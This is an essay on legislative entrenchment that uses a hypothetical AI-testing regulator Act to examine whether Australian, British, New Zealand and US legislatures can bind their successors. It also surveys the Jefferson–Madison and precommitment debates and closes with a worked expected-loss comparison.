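An Act closing an AI regulator abolishes an executive body and relieves private companies of a duty, so it is not about any of those things. Dixon had said that the power in the 1865 Act did not extend to the executive, and section 6 closely follows that Act's wording. The Proportional Representation Society of Australia, which campaigns on voting systems, makes the same distinction. It thinks that New South Wales's special rules about how voters elect its Parliament probably bind, while clauses in Victoria's constitution about privatising water supplies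 probably do not. The Society has no legal authority, but its reading fits the wording of section 6.

Double entrenchment, which applies the two-thirds requirement to the two-thirds clause itself, would not protect the regulator. The clause is a rule about Parliament's procedure, so repealing it might well take two thirds. But a hostile majority can repeal the testing duty and abolish the regulator by an ordinary vote without touching the clause, because those repeals are not laws about Parliament.

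Section 6 applies only to the states. The federal constitution provides that each house of Parliament decides questions by a majority of votes, so an ordinary federal Act probably could not require more.

### Two thirds for an early election

Britain has tried a statutory supermajority, though not one that governed repeal. Under section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* (2011), the House of Commons could call an early election by passing a motion with the votes of two thirds of all its seats, including vacant ones. That meant 434 MPs. (A lost vote of no confidence offered another route.)

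Theresa May easily met the threshold in April 2017, when her motion passed by 522 votes to 13, as the House of Commons Library reports. Boris Johnson's motion on 4 September 2019 received 298 votes to 56, but UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election* records it as a defeat because it fell 136 votes short of the threshold. After two more motions failed, the government introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December. As ordinary legislation, the bill needed only a simple majority, and it became the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019.

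This did not test Jennings's theory, because the 2011 Act set a threshold for a motion and did not purport to set one for a later Act. MPs had two ways to reach the same result and took the easier one. The example Act would have the same problem if its clause covered repeal but let a majority exempt every AI model from testing without repealing the Act.

### New Zealand's reserved provisions and the water clause

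New Zealand has put a supermajority rule for repeal into an ordinary Act. Section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993 protects six provisions, including those on the voting age and the length of a parliamentary term. Changing any of them requires the votes of 75 per cent of all members of the House of Representatives, Parliament's only chamber, or a majority in a referendum. Parliament first enacted the rule unanimously in 1956.

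The rule does not protect itself from repeal. Oakley reports that the legislators of 1956 thought it had only moral and political force, and that they left it unprotected so that no court would have to decide what happened if a later Parliament overrode it.

No Parliament has yet exploited that gap by repealing section 268 first. In 1975 the Speaker ruled that an amendment with a simple majority had failed because it fell short of 75 per cent. In 2018 the Solicitor-General conceded in *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General* that an Act passed in breach of section 268 would be invalid. The Supreme Court declined to decide the point but said the "pendulum" had swung towards enforcement. Some lawyers now think it hardly matters that section 268 does not protect itself. They rely on remarks in *Jackson*, where three of the judges said the House of Commons could not use the Parliament Act procedure to remove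 a limit on that procedure and then do what the limit had forbidden. The comparison is imperfect because the Parliament Acts offer a second way of making law and leave the ordinary way open.

It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the clause, because the parties agreed on the protected rules before they entrenched them, and each has reason to fear what its opponents might do to the electoral system. A contested policy lacks these advantages, as the Green Party found in 2022.

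The Labour government was reorganising the country's water services, and its cabinet had agreed in April to protect public ownership with a clause requiring a 75 per cent majority for repeal. The House's standing orders, its rules of procedure, required an entrenching clause to pass by the same majority it set for repeal. Labour could not get 75 per cent support and dropped the idea. On 22 November the Green MP Eugenie Sage proposed an amendment with a 60 per cent threshold, which Labour and the Greens could reach together. It passed by 74 votes to 43, or 62 per cent of the House. The amendment to the New Zealand Parliament's *Water Services Entities Bill* (2022) also allowed repeal by referendum and, like section 268, was not itself entrenched.

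Hardly anyone noticed the clause until Dean Knight, a law academic, pointed it out. Eight constitutional lawyers then wrote to the government, saying that the clause extended entrenchment from the foundations of the constitution to social policy. Sage told the NZ Herald that she did not think it would set a precedent, and the Greens stressed that it covered only privatisation and used a lower threshold than constitutional rules do. But the low threshold worried Chris Hipkins, the Leader of the House. In RNZ's *Parliament cancels a reservation* (2022), he imagined a government with 55 per cent of the seats requiring a 55 per cent vote to repeal its sentencing laws. Its opponents could campaign on repeal, win 54 per cent of the seats and still be unable to repeal them.

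Labour called the clause a mistake, and on 6 December the House removed it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens opposed. The bill became law without it, and the next government repealed the whole scheme, as Russell McVeagh's *Select committee reports back on the third and final bill* notes. In August 2023 the House changed its rules so that a select committee must take public submissions on any entrenchment proposal before the full House considers it.

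The episode may have led to a firmer rule than the one it broke. Oakley argues that two constitutional conventions now exist, one confining entrenchment to the workings of representative democracy and the other fixing the threshold at 75 per cent. The New Zealand Law Society was less sure in its *Review of Standing Orders 2023* (2023), since the House had just voted for a clause that breached the supposed convention, but it allowed that the clause's withdrawal might have established one. Either way, a supporter of the example Act would meet the same objection as Sage, because AI testing is a policy on which parties can be expected to disagree.

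### Drafting the example Act

In Britain, the drafters would do better to replace the two-thirds vote with a referendum. The clause would forbid anyone to present a repeal bill for royal assent until voters had approved it, and the same rule would apply to repealing the clause itself. Dixon imagined a clause like this, and it avoids Goldsworthy's objection to supermajorities. Lady Hale also gave it some support in *Jackson*, where she suggested that if Parliament can drop the requirement for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to add a requirement for a referendum or a special majority. Her remark did not bind later courts, and the clause would still fail under the orthodox view.

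A hostile government would probably pass a one-line repeal that began "notwithstanding" the referendum clause, obtain royal assent quickly and leave its opponents to sue. Dixon's stronger answer applied only before assent, and the Bill of Rights 1689 makes British courts most unlikely to halt a bill before then. If the drafters kept the two-thirds vote in both houses and the courts enforced it, a prime minister could still try the South African method of adding members, since there is no legal limit on new appointments to the House of Lords. Young concludes that legal and political protection work best together, but on these facts the legal protection would add little beyond the embarrassment of cancelling a referendum the public had been promised.

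New Zealand's judges seem more willing to enforce a special repeal procedure, but its politicians are stricter about which laws deserve one. The best draft would protect only the provisions on AI systems that could interfere with elections, set the usual threshold of 75 per cent or a referendum, and apply the same threshold to repealing the clause itself. In Oakley's view, the courts should enforce such a clause, but it would not cover a general duty to test commercial models. The drafters would need 75 per cent of the House to enact the clause, so they would need support from the parties most likely to repeal the Act later. Even then, a hostile majority could repeal everything except the election rules.

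In an Australian state, the drafters would have to build oversight into Parliament itself. They might create a permanent parliamentary committee with the power to demand developers' test results, and require a referendum to abolish the committee or the clause protecting it. Section 6 might well cover the referendum requirement, but it would not cover developers' duty to run the tests. A later majority could repeal that duty by an ordinary vote, leaving the committee with no results to demand.

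## Can the US Congress entrench a statute?

The US Constitution has no provision like section 6. It neither requires Congress to follow procedures that an earlier Congress set nor forbids Congress to set them. The American rule against entrenchment comes from Supreme Court opinions, which state it confidently but seldom explain it. In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate* (1987), Julian Eule counted only a few decisions that invoked the rule and found "no real analysis" in them.

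### What the Supreme Court has decided

The Supreme Court stated the rule early, in a case it decided against the later legislature. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold some 35 million acres of western land to four companies for $500,000. The companies had bribed most of the members who voted for the sale, and in 1796 a newly elected legislature cancelled it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a dispute between two later owners, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that, for general laws, "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". But he held that the land grant was a contract and that Georgia could not revoke it. His statement about general laws was a passing remark, because the decision did not depend on it.

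The Ohio county seat case came closer to deciding the point. To get the seat in 1846, the residents of Canfield gave a $5,000 bond, donated land and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature voted to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed and Youngstown's residents supplied buildings worth at least $100,000. The people of Canfield sued. Their lawyer, the future president James Garfield, argued that Ohio had made a contract with them and broken it.

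In *Newton v. Commissioners*, the US Supreme Court gave two reasons why Ohio could move a county seat it had "permanently" established. First, a state cannot make a binding contract about "governmental subjects" such as the location of its courts, because each legislature must be as free as the last to respond to events. Second, even if there was a contract, Ohio had kept it, because establishing the seat permanently only meant putting it there with the intention that it should stay, not promising never to move it.

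Either answer would have been enough to decide the case. Garfield's successors might dismiss the first as unnecessary, but American courts generally treat each of two independent grounds as binding. The larger difficulty is that *Newton* concerned a state legislature and a contract claim, and nobody had required a special majority for moving the courthouse.

Congress's power to entrench a statute came up in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), a US Supreme Court case. Congress had "perpetually dedicated" Rock Creek Park in Washington to public enjoyment and charged neighbouring landowners for the benefit to their property. When a later Congress ordered a fire station built in the park, the landowners claimed that they had paid for a permanent park. The court replied that the dedication expressed only "the will of a particular Congress", which did not bind later ones. But it had already found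 that the first Congress never tried to give up its power to change the park's use, so it did not need to decide whether Congress could have done so. Posner and Vermeule therefore say that the court avoided the question of entrenchment by interpreting the statute aggressively.

In *Dorsey*, the rule did affect the result. The US Supreme Court recounted that Hill, one of the two defendants, sold 53 grams of crack cocaine in 2007. Before he was sentenced, Congress raised the quantities that triggered minimum sentences, which would cut his minimum from ten years to five. The 1871 statute on criminal penalties required express words for the new Act to cover earlier offences, and the Act had none. The court applied it to Hill anyway, by five votes to four according to SCOTUSblog's *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). The four dissenters thought that Congress had not overridden the 1871 statute even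 by implication, but they agreed that a demand for express words could not bind Congress.

All nine justices therefore rejected a form of entrenchment that Posner and Vermeule had defended ten years earlier. Posner and Vermeule thought a statute could validly require later statutes to modify it only expressly, to stop Congress from repealing it by accident or at an interest group's request. One of their examples was the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the rules for how federal agencies make decisions and contains such a clause. After *Dorsey*, such a clause can still influence how a court reads an ambiguous statute, but it gives way when the later Congress's meaning is clear.

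### What the government can promise by contract

*Fletcher* also established the main exception to the rule. The Constitution's Contracts Clause forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts, so a state that sells land cannot reclaim it by repealing the law that authorised the sale. If the exception covered every promise a legislature made, a state legislature could bind its successors just by making a promise, and the court soon had to limit it.

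*Newton* set one limit by excluding governmental subjects. *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) applied a similar limit to a company that had paid for its privileges. In 1867 Mississippi gave the company a 25-year charter to run lotteries. A new state constitution then banned lotteries, and the state went to court to stop the company from holding them. The company relied on its charter and lost. The Supreme Court held that a legislature cannot bargain away the police power, a state's general power to protect public health, safety and morals. It reasoned that anyone who buys a lottery charter should know that the state may withdraw it.

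The Contracts Clause does not apply to Congress, but the federal government can still owe damages when it breaks its own contracts. The leading case, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of mortgage lenders failed. Regulators persuaded healthier lenders to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count an accounting asset called goodwill towards their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. Three of the buyers then fell short of the requirements, or nearly did, and regulators seized two of them.

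Seven of the nine justices held the government liable. The leading opinion discussed the rule against entrenchment at length and found no conflict with it. On its reading, regulators had not promised that the law would stay the same. They had promised to bear the cost if it changed. Congress kept its power to regulate lenders as it liked, but the government had to compensate those it had made promises to. (Posner and Vermeule attribute this result to the Contracts Clause, which is a mistake, since the leading opinion relied on ordinary contract law.)

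If Congress repealed the example Act, the ten-year agreements with testing laboratories would therefore oblige the government only to pay money. Congress could close the regulator, cancel the tests and pay the laboratories whatever the contracts entitled them to, which would be a trivial sum for a government that spends trillions of dollars a year.

Contracts would probably be more useful to opponents of oversight than to its supporters. Suppose a Congress friendly to developers authorised agreements to compensate them for the cost of any future testing rules. A later Congress could still impose the rules, but each developer could claim lost revenue, and the total might be large enough to make Congress hesitate. Courts would recognise such a promise only if its wording were very clear. People whom a badly tested model might harm have no comparable contract to enforce if Congress abolishes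 the tests.

### The case for letting Congress bind itself

Posner and Vermeule think the rule against entrenchment has no good justification, and they begin with the constitutional text. Article I gives Congress the "legislative Powers herein granted". They argue that this phrase distinguishes Congress's powers from those of the president and the courts, but does not divide them between one Congress and the next. Article I also lists things Congress may not do, such as making an act criminal after someone has done it. The framers wrote these limits down even though English lawyers already recognised several of them, so they could also have written down a ban on entrenchment if they had wanted one.

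Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the framers built the traditional ban on entrenchment into the Constitution. They add that entrenchment would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. Posner and Vermeule disagree because an entrenched statute, unlike an amendment, could not abolish free speech or give Congress new powers, and because an amendment could overturn it.

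This reply answers only part of the objection. Posner and Vermeule's theory would also permit a clause that forbade repeal even by a unanimous vote. If the example Act contained one, 51 senators and 218 representatives could pass it with the president's signature, but repealing its AI testing requirement would take a constitutional amendment, approved by two thirds of both houses and 38 states.

The Constitution's text poses a more specific problem for the clause in the example Act. Under Article I, a bill becomes law if both houses pass it and the president signs it, and the Supreme Court has long taken "pass" to mean by a majority of the members voting. Posner and Vermeule answer that a repeal could be properly passed and still have no legal force. Courts would likewise refuse to enforce a censorship law, however many votes it received. But they would refuse because the censorship law conflicts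 with the Constitution, whereas the repeal would conflict only with another statute.

They also concede that Congress cannot alter the voting rules in Article I. If those rules require a simple majority, a clause requiring a two-thirds vote is invalid. A judge could therefore accept their whole theory and still strike down the last clause of the example Act. A clause that banned repeal for ten years would avoid this objection because it restricts the content of later laws without changing the voting rules.

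Posner and Vermeule say that endorsements of the rule are surprisingly hard to find among the founders. Alexander Hamilton wrote that a later statute prevails over an earlier one, but he called this a "mere rule of construction", which suggests that an earlier Congress could displace it. They also cite a 1790 letter in which James Madison recognised a class of laws that a legislature could not revoke at will.

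The letter is weaker evidence than they suggest. Madison was describing laws that involved "stipulations", and his main concern was public debts and other promises on which people had relied, which is close to the contract exception. Rappaport and McGinnis cite other early comments by Madison as evidence for the ban. Virginia's Statute for Religious Freedom, which Thomas Jefferson wrote and Madison steered through the legislature in 1786, is a well-known endorsement of the ban. In it, the assembly conceded that it had "no power to restrain the acts of succeeding assemblies" and that declaring the statute irrevocable would have no legal effect.

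Posner and Vermeule also argue against relying on tradition at all. The rule against entrenchment is supposed to stop past legislatures from controlling the present, so it would be odd to accept the rule because past legislatures followed it. This argument works against someone who thinks that past practice binds Congress by itself, but not against Rappaport and McGinnis, who use that practice as evidence of what the Constitution meant when the states ratified it.

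The court's reason in *Newton* was that every legislature has equal power. Posner and Vermeule object that legislatures would still be formally equal if each could bind the next. They also point to sunset clauses, which nobody considers unconstitutional, although they too can thwart a later majority by ending a law it wants to keep. But 51 senators can vote to restore a law that has expired, while they can't vote to remove one that is entrenched.

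Eule based the rule on elections instead. He argued that legislators are agents whom the people appoint for a limited term, and that they cannot bind the people after that term ends. Posner and Vermeule compare Congress to a company's board of directors, which also serves for a limited term but can sign contracts that last for decades. They add that if a mandate ended with each election, every statute should lapse then too.

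Eule argued that a later Congress accepts an old statute by leaving it in place. Posner and Vermeule reject this because repeal takes time and political effort, so inaction may not mean agreement. They are right that inaction is a weak form of consent, but entrenchment removes even that, because a majority that would repeal the law if it could has not accepted it.

Their broadest argument is that legislatures constrain their successors all the time. They return to the law against bicycles in the park and imagine that Congress, instead of entrenching it, replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority wants bicycles but doesn't want to pay for new concrete. Both the gravel and a two-thirds clause keep bicycles out by making change too hard, so they see no reason to permit one and forbid the other. They argue that critics of entrenchment also accept control over the future when it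 comes from agencies that are hard to dismantle or courts that follow their own old decisions.

One possible answer, which Posner and Vermeule attribute to the legal scholar Michael Klarman, is that governing in the present always has some influence on the future, but a legislature that entrenches a statute seeks control that present policy does not require. Posner and Vermeule reply that entrenchment has present benefits too. For example, a government might borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that only a supermajority could cancel the debt.

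The point about motive is fair, but a majority that wants bicycles badly enough can get around the gravel by paying for new concrete, just as Congress could change the banking rules in *Winstar* and pay damages. Under the two-thirds clause, the same majority has to persuade opponents of bicycles or replace them with new members.

Posner and Vermeule argue that a later Congress has a legal duty to obey an entrenched statute, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce that duty. They compare it to constitutional duties that Congress might have even though no court will enforce them. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that leaving enforcement out makes their case incoherent. That may be too harsh in theory, because unenforceable legal duties can exist. But the omission is a serious problem for someone drafting a law, who expects the next majority to be hostile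 and therefore unlikely to obey a clause it can safely ignore.

Sterk also warns that interest groups would abuse the power. Posner and Vermeule had anticipated this and suggested that a lobby might pay more for an entrenched law but spend less on defending it afterwards. They offer no evidence about which effect is larger.

*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is another reply to Posner and Vermeule. (This John Roberts is a law professor, not the chief justice.) In a 1997 article on the filibuster, Chemerinsky and Catherine Fisk had already argued that entrenched rules obstruct the electorate's right to govern as it wishes. Posner and Vermeule answered that the Constitution also obstructs that right. However, the Constitution needed the approval of nine states to take effect, while the example Act could pass by a single vote.

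Rappaport and McGinnis turn that difference into a test. They presume that an entrenched law is undesirable unless it is symmetric, meaning that it passed by the same supermajority its repeal would require. They argue that the higher threshold should produce better laws and so make up for the danger of being unable to change them. New Zealand's standing orders contained a similar rule. The example Act would need 67 votes in the Senate to meet Rappaport and McGinnis's test. The test covers only whether an entrenchment is desirable, and they would still call the clause unconstitutional because they think the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to entrench statutes.

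Later scholars have mostly asked when entrenchment does any good, rather than whether Congress has the power to entrench. In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) finds that the answer depends on the costs of changing a law. When those costs vary, he thinks the case for entrenchment is even stronger than scholars had realised. When they are fixed, only a major change to an outdated law is worth the effort, but entrenchment encourages only minor changes. The example Act's computation threshold might well need a major change. Levinson and Sachs doubt that courts have good grounds for condemning formal entrenchment while tolerating functional entrenchment. Their doubt could support allowing both or policing both, and no court has adopted either position.

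### Medicare's payment board

Congress came close to entrenching a law in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. The Act provided for an Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. If officials projected that spending per patient would exceed a target, the board had to propose savings. The government would then put the proposal into effect unless Congress passed an alternative. The designers expected Congress to give in to hospitals and doctors, so they tried to make the process hard to undo.

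They barred both houses from considering any bill to change the special procedure for the board's proposals, and let the Senate waive this ban only by a three-fifths vote. They also set out a way to abolish the process. A member had to introduce a joint resolution, in words the Act prescribed, between 1 January and 1 February 2017. Three fifths of all the members of each house had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017.

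Critics such as Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, read the Act as forbidding repeal at any other time. But the Act never said that an ordinary repeal would be void. It also described these procedures as rules of the two houses and recognised that either house could change its own rules at any time, so repeal was easier than the drafters had made it look. Posner and Vermeule had noticed the same kind of proviso in earlier statutes on congressional procedure.

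An Arizona surgeon challenged the board's powers, but a federal appeals court dismissed that claim as premature in *Coons v. Lew* (2014) because it depended on payment cuts that might never happen. Medicare spending grew more slowly than the target, so the law never called for a proposal and the cuts never happened. Neither Obama nor Donald Trump nominated any members.

The empty seats alone would not have stopped the process, because the Act required the health secretary to write the proposal if the board failed to. This was a better safeguard than the restrictions on repeal, since the savings would have continued even if a hostile president refused to appoint anyone.

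The August 2017 deadline passed without a resolution. In February 2018 Congress abolished the board anyway, in a section of a large budget bill. The Senate passed the bill by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. Three fifths of a full House is 261, so the repeal came after the deadline and fell short of the required majority in the House. Trump signed the bill, and the repeal took effect.

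No court ruled on the restrictions, and the board was easy to abolish because members of both parties disliked it and it had no staff or beneficiaries to defend it. Still, Congress acted as if the special repeal procedure were optional. A later Congress would probably treat the example Act's two-thirds clause the same way.

### Who could sue over the example Act

If Congress repeals the example Act by 52 votes to 48 in the Senate, the head of the regulator loses their salary, which is the kind of concrete harm federal courts require before hearing a case. The dispute would also be familiar to judges, who often decide which of two conflicting statutes is the law. A developer could raise the same question by refusing a test and citing the repeal in its defence. The question would therefore probably reach a court, but only after the repeal had taken effect.

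The court could decide the case without saying much about entrenchment, by holding that Article I lets a majority pass any bill, including a repeal, and that a statute cannot change this. The government might also rely on *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), in which the Supreme Court refused to question the presiding officers' signed certification that Congress had passed a bill. If the court did reach the broader rule, it could cite *Newton* for the principle and *Dorsey* for its application to Congress. It could hardly avoid the question the way *Reichelderfer* did, because a clause that demands a two-thirds vote plainly tries to bind later Congresses. On any of these grounds, the former head of the regulator would almost certainly lose.

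The outcome is less predictable if the Senate chooses to honour the clause. If the presiding officer declares the repeal defeated because 52 votes are too few, no bill goes to the president and the old Act stays in force. The majority would struggle to get a court to intervene. In *Common Cause v. Biden* (2012), a federal court dismissed a suit against the Senate filibuster, partly because it thought that ruling on the Senate's procedures would violate the separation of powers. Posner and Vermeule cite *Metzenbaum v. FERC* (1982), in which an appeals court refused to consider whether Congress had broken procedures laid down in an energy statute.

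The clause is therefore most likely to hold when no court hears the case. But the 52 senators who voted for the repeal could also vote to overrule the presiding officer.

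## Should today's majority bind tomorrow's?

If American courts enforced the last clause of the example Act, people who were children when Congress passed it would grow up under a law they could not repeal, even if most of them opposed it. In the first year of the US Constitution, people were already disputing whether anyone has the right to bind later generations in this way.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

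In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson denied that one generation can bind another. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright. If a landowner had a natural right to make his successors pay his debts, Jefferson reasoned, he could use up the produce of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A society can pass a law that makes heirs pay, but he argued that no lawgiver stands above two successive generations, so they relate to each other as independent nations do.

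To work out how long a debt or a law could last, Jefferson treated a generation as over once most of the adults alive at the time of the decision had died. Using a table of 23,994 deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

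Jefferson's figure measures how fast a population turns over, so it is a poor guide to how long a law keeps its support. In his imaginary society, 18,675 people turn 21 each year, about 5 per cent of all adults. Suppose a law starts with 52 per cent support, supporters and opponents die at the same rate, and every new adult opposes it. The law would lose its majority in about nine months. If new adults mostly agree with their parents instead, it could keep its majority for centuries.

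Jefferson's more lasting point is that the power to repeal a law does not leave a generation as free as it would be if the law expired. He expected critics to treat the two as equivalent, and answered that they would be only if majorities always got their way. In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a law that most people dislike can survive because nobody manages to repeal it.

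Thomas Paine was less demanding. He wrote *The Rights of Man* in answer to Edmund Burke, the British politician who had attacked the French Revolution. Burke had relied on a declaration in which the Parliament of 1688 submitted itself and its "posterities" to the new monarchs for ever. Paine called this "governing beyond the grave" and said that no parliament had ever had such a power. He accepted old laws because he thought the living consent to a law if they could repeal it and don't. A clause meant to last for ever was void, in his view, because it left them no chance to consent.

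The example Act is legitimate by Paine's standard without its last clause. The case is less clear with the clause, because Paine was attacking laws that nobody could ever change, and 67 senators and 290 representatives could still repeal this one. His reasoning still counts against the clause, because if 60 senators tried to repeal the Act and failed, its survival would not show that the living accept it.

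### Madison and Burke on inherited obligations

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the respect that comes with age. He thought each renewal would stir up factions and might leave the country with no government at all. He also expected trouble if ordinary laws expired. Most property rights depend on them, so property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones.

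He also applied Jefferson's point about repeal to renewal. The obstacles that prevent a majority from repealing a bad law can also prevent it from renewing a good one. Jefferson's scheme therefore shifts the power of factions and bribes to whoever gains when a law lapses. For an AI testing law, that would include developers who want to skip the tests.

Madison also argued from fairness. The living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and a debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born. He proposed that the dead may impose obligations on the living as long as these do not exceed the benefits they passed on. A law that prevented an irreversible AI disaster would do well on this test. But somebody has to weigh the benefits against the obligations, and the majority that passes a law will be inclined to overrate its benefits.

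Madison thought it was impossible to avoid relying on tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they do not object to it. He pointed out that even the rule that a majority may bind a minority comes from an earlier agreement, which could have required a larger share of the votes. Anyone who rejects all inherited rules in the name of today's majority therefore also rejects the reason for obeying that majority. This is a good reply to Jefferson but a weaker defense of the example Act, because Madison was thinking of a society's fundamental constitution, whereas 51 senators could add a two-thirds clause to any statute.

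Burke had a better argument than the one Paine attacked. He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because its ends "cannot be obtained in many generations" (quoted more fully in The Catholic Thing's *A Fruitful Partnership*, 2008). In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he compared building a state to an experimental science. He argued that the effects of a political change may take a long time to appear, so institutions that have worked well over a long period deserve protection from reformers guided by theory.

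That is a reason to hesitate before abolishing an old regulator, but it doesn't support entrenching a new, untested one. Burke would probably have been somewhat suspicious of a statute designed from first principles to govern an unfamiliar technology. But he also thought that people need restraints on their passions and have a right to them, and that the restraining power must come from outside themselves. Later writers used a Greek myth to develop this idea.

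### Ulysses and his rowers

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. This is an example of precommitment, in which a person limits their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. A legislature might do the same if it expected a future panic or lobbying campaign to distort its judgement. Spinoza drew this comparison between people and states in the seventeenth century, in a passage quoted in *Ulysses Unbound*. His example was the kings of Persia, who could not repeal laws once they had made them.

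Stephen Holmes used precommitment to defend constitutions against Jefferson's complaint. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asked how to reconcile government by consent with a founding convention that pre-empts the consent of later generations. He answered that some restraints make democracy more effective, an argument he developed in *Passions and Constraint* (1995). For example, a rule that fixes the date of the next election stops the present majority from postponing the vote. Without it, later majorities might never get the chance to govern. In a review of the book, St. John points out that Holmes defends such restraints by their results, whereas other liberals appeal to individual rights.

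The argument works best for rules that keep later voters able to decide, such as those on elections and free speech. A ban on releasing untested AI models is a policy, and entrenching it takes a choice away from later voters without helping them decide anything else. Requiring developers to report their test results to Congress is closer to what Holmes had in mind, because a later majority that knows what the models can do can better judge how to regulate them, or whether to regulate them at all.

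Jon Elster, the social theorist who did most to popularise the Ulysses comparison, later doubted it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's criticism that nobody in politics tries to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He added that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, had put wax in his rowers' ears.

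The example Act fits Seip's description rather well. The senators who write its last clause trust themselves to keep the Act, but they expect to lose an election and want to restrain the winners.

Jeremy Waldron's objection would apply even if the same people sat in Congress throughout. Ulysses and his crew agree beforehand that the song will make him irrational, and he would still say so after the ship had passed, but citizens disagree about justice and policy when they pass a law and still disagree ten years later. Waldron thinks entrenchment is usually more like a case he imagines in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). A woman settles her religious doubts, locks up her theology books, and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Weeks later the doubts come back and she asks for it. If the friend refuses, he takes sides between two views she has held sincerely, since she was no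 more rational when she locked up the books than when she asked for the key.

*Constitutional Precommitment* (2009), which tries to revive Holmes's position, concedes that most scholars think Waldron settled the matter. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the poem, but in a dispute over AI the two sides will disagree about which majority to trust. Supporters of the Act will say that industry money has swayed the later majority. Opponents will say that the earlier majority legislated in a panic and that Congress has since learned better.

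Waldron's objection is weaker when legislators privately agree that the tests are needed but vote for repeal because a donor wants it. That is a failure of will, much like the one Ulysses feared. But these legislators will claim to have changed their minds, and a two-thirds clause also stops legislators who sincerely have.

### As hard to pass as to repeal

Rappaport and McGinnis propose a presumption in favour of symmetry, under which the example Act would need 67 Senate votes to pass if its repeal takes 67. The presumption is meant to separate entrenchments that improve on ordinary decisions from those that just protect a legislature's current preferences, and applying it doesn't require deciding which majority was thinking clearly.

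Whether the Act passed the Senate with 51 votes or 67, 60 senators who want to repeal it ten years later will fail, because the other 40 can block them. Symmetry therefore doesn't free the later majority. Its benefit comes when the Act is being passed, because 67 senators will nearly always include members of both parties, and a party that may soon be governing has good reason to refuse a law that would bind it.

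They have since made a similar case for the US Constitution. According to Law & Liberty, their later book argues that following the Constitution's original meaning has good consequences because supermajorities enacted the document and its amendments.

A large majority isn't always a careful one, though. The Senate passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, by 98 to 1 about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That vote would easily have met the symmetry test. Congress gave several of the new powers an expiry date, which is nearly the opposite of entrenching them. A serious AI accident could produce a similar vote, so the test might work better with a delay between the first vote and the second.

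The symmetry test also constrains supporters of oversight. Even if 55 senators is the most support they will ever have, under the test they should pass an ordinary law, which a later majority could repeal.

### When the rule may be wrong

Gilbert complains that scholars put either stability or democracy first without explaining how to weigh the two. An example with invented numbers can at least show what the weighing depends on.

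Suppose Congress has passed a rule on AI testing, and the chance that the rule is mistaken is *p*. Losing the rule would do society 100 units of harm if it is sound, and keeping it would do 50 if it is mistaken. When a simple majority can repeal the rule, industry pressure has a 40 per cent chance of getting a sound rule repealed, and Congress has an 80 per cent chance of removing a mistaken one. Entrenchment prevents both kinds of repeal.

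Without entrenchment, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 0.4 × 100, from losing a sound rule, plus *p* × 0.2 × 50, from failing to remove a mistaken one. With entrenchment, it is *p* × 50.

| Chance that the rule is mistaken | Expected loss without entrenchment | Expected loss with entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 5 |
| 30% | 31 | 15 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 16 | 40 |

On these numbers, Congress should entrench the rule if the chance of a mistake is below 50 per cent. That break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. It falls to 20 per cent if industry pressure has only a 10 per cent chance of success. It rises to about 91 per cent if losing a sound rule would do 1,000 units of harm, because a catastrophic model might be released, and someone who fears catastrophe could then justify entrenching almost anything. But a mistaken rule can also lead to a catastrophe, for instance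 by exempting the models that most need testing. If both harms are 1,000 units, the break-even point is 33 per cent.

The example Act contains provisions with very different chances of being wrong. One requires a public body to test powerful models before release and authorises it to stop a dangerous one. This would be a mistake if AI turned out to be harmless, or if outside tests never found anything that developers had missed. Another provision defines "powerful" by the computation used in training. That definition will probably be out of date within a few years, because developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of ability. If the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent for the oversight function and 80 per cent for the definition, entrenching the function cuts the expected loss from 37 to 5, while entrenching the definition raises it from 16 to 40.

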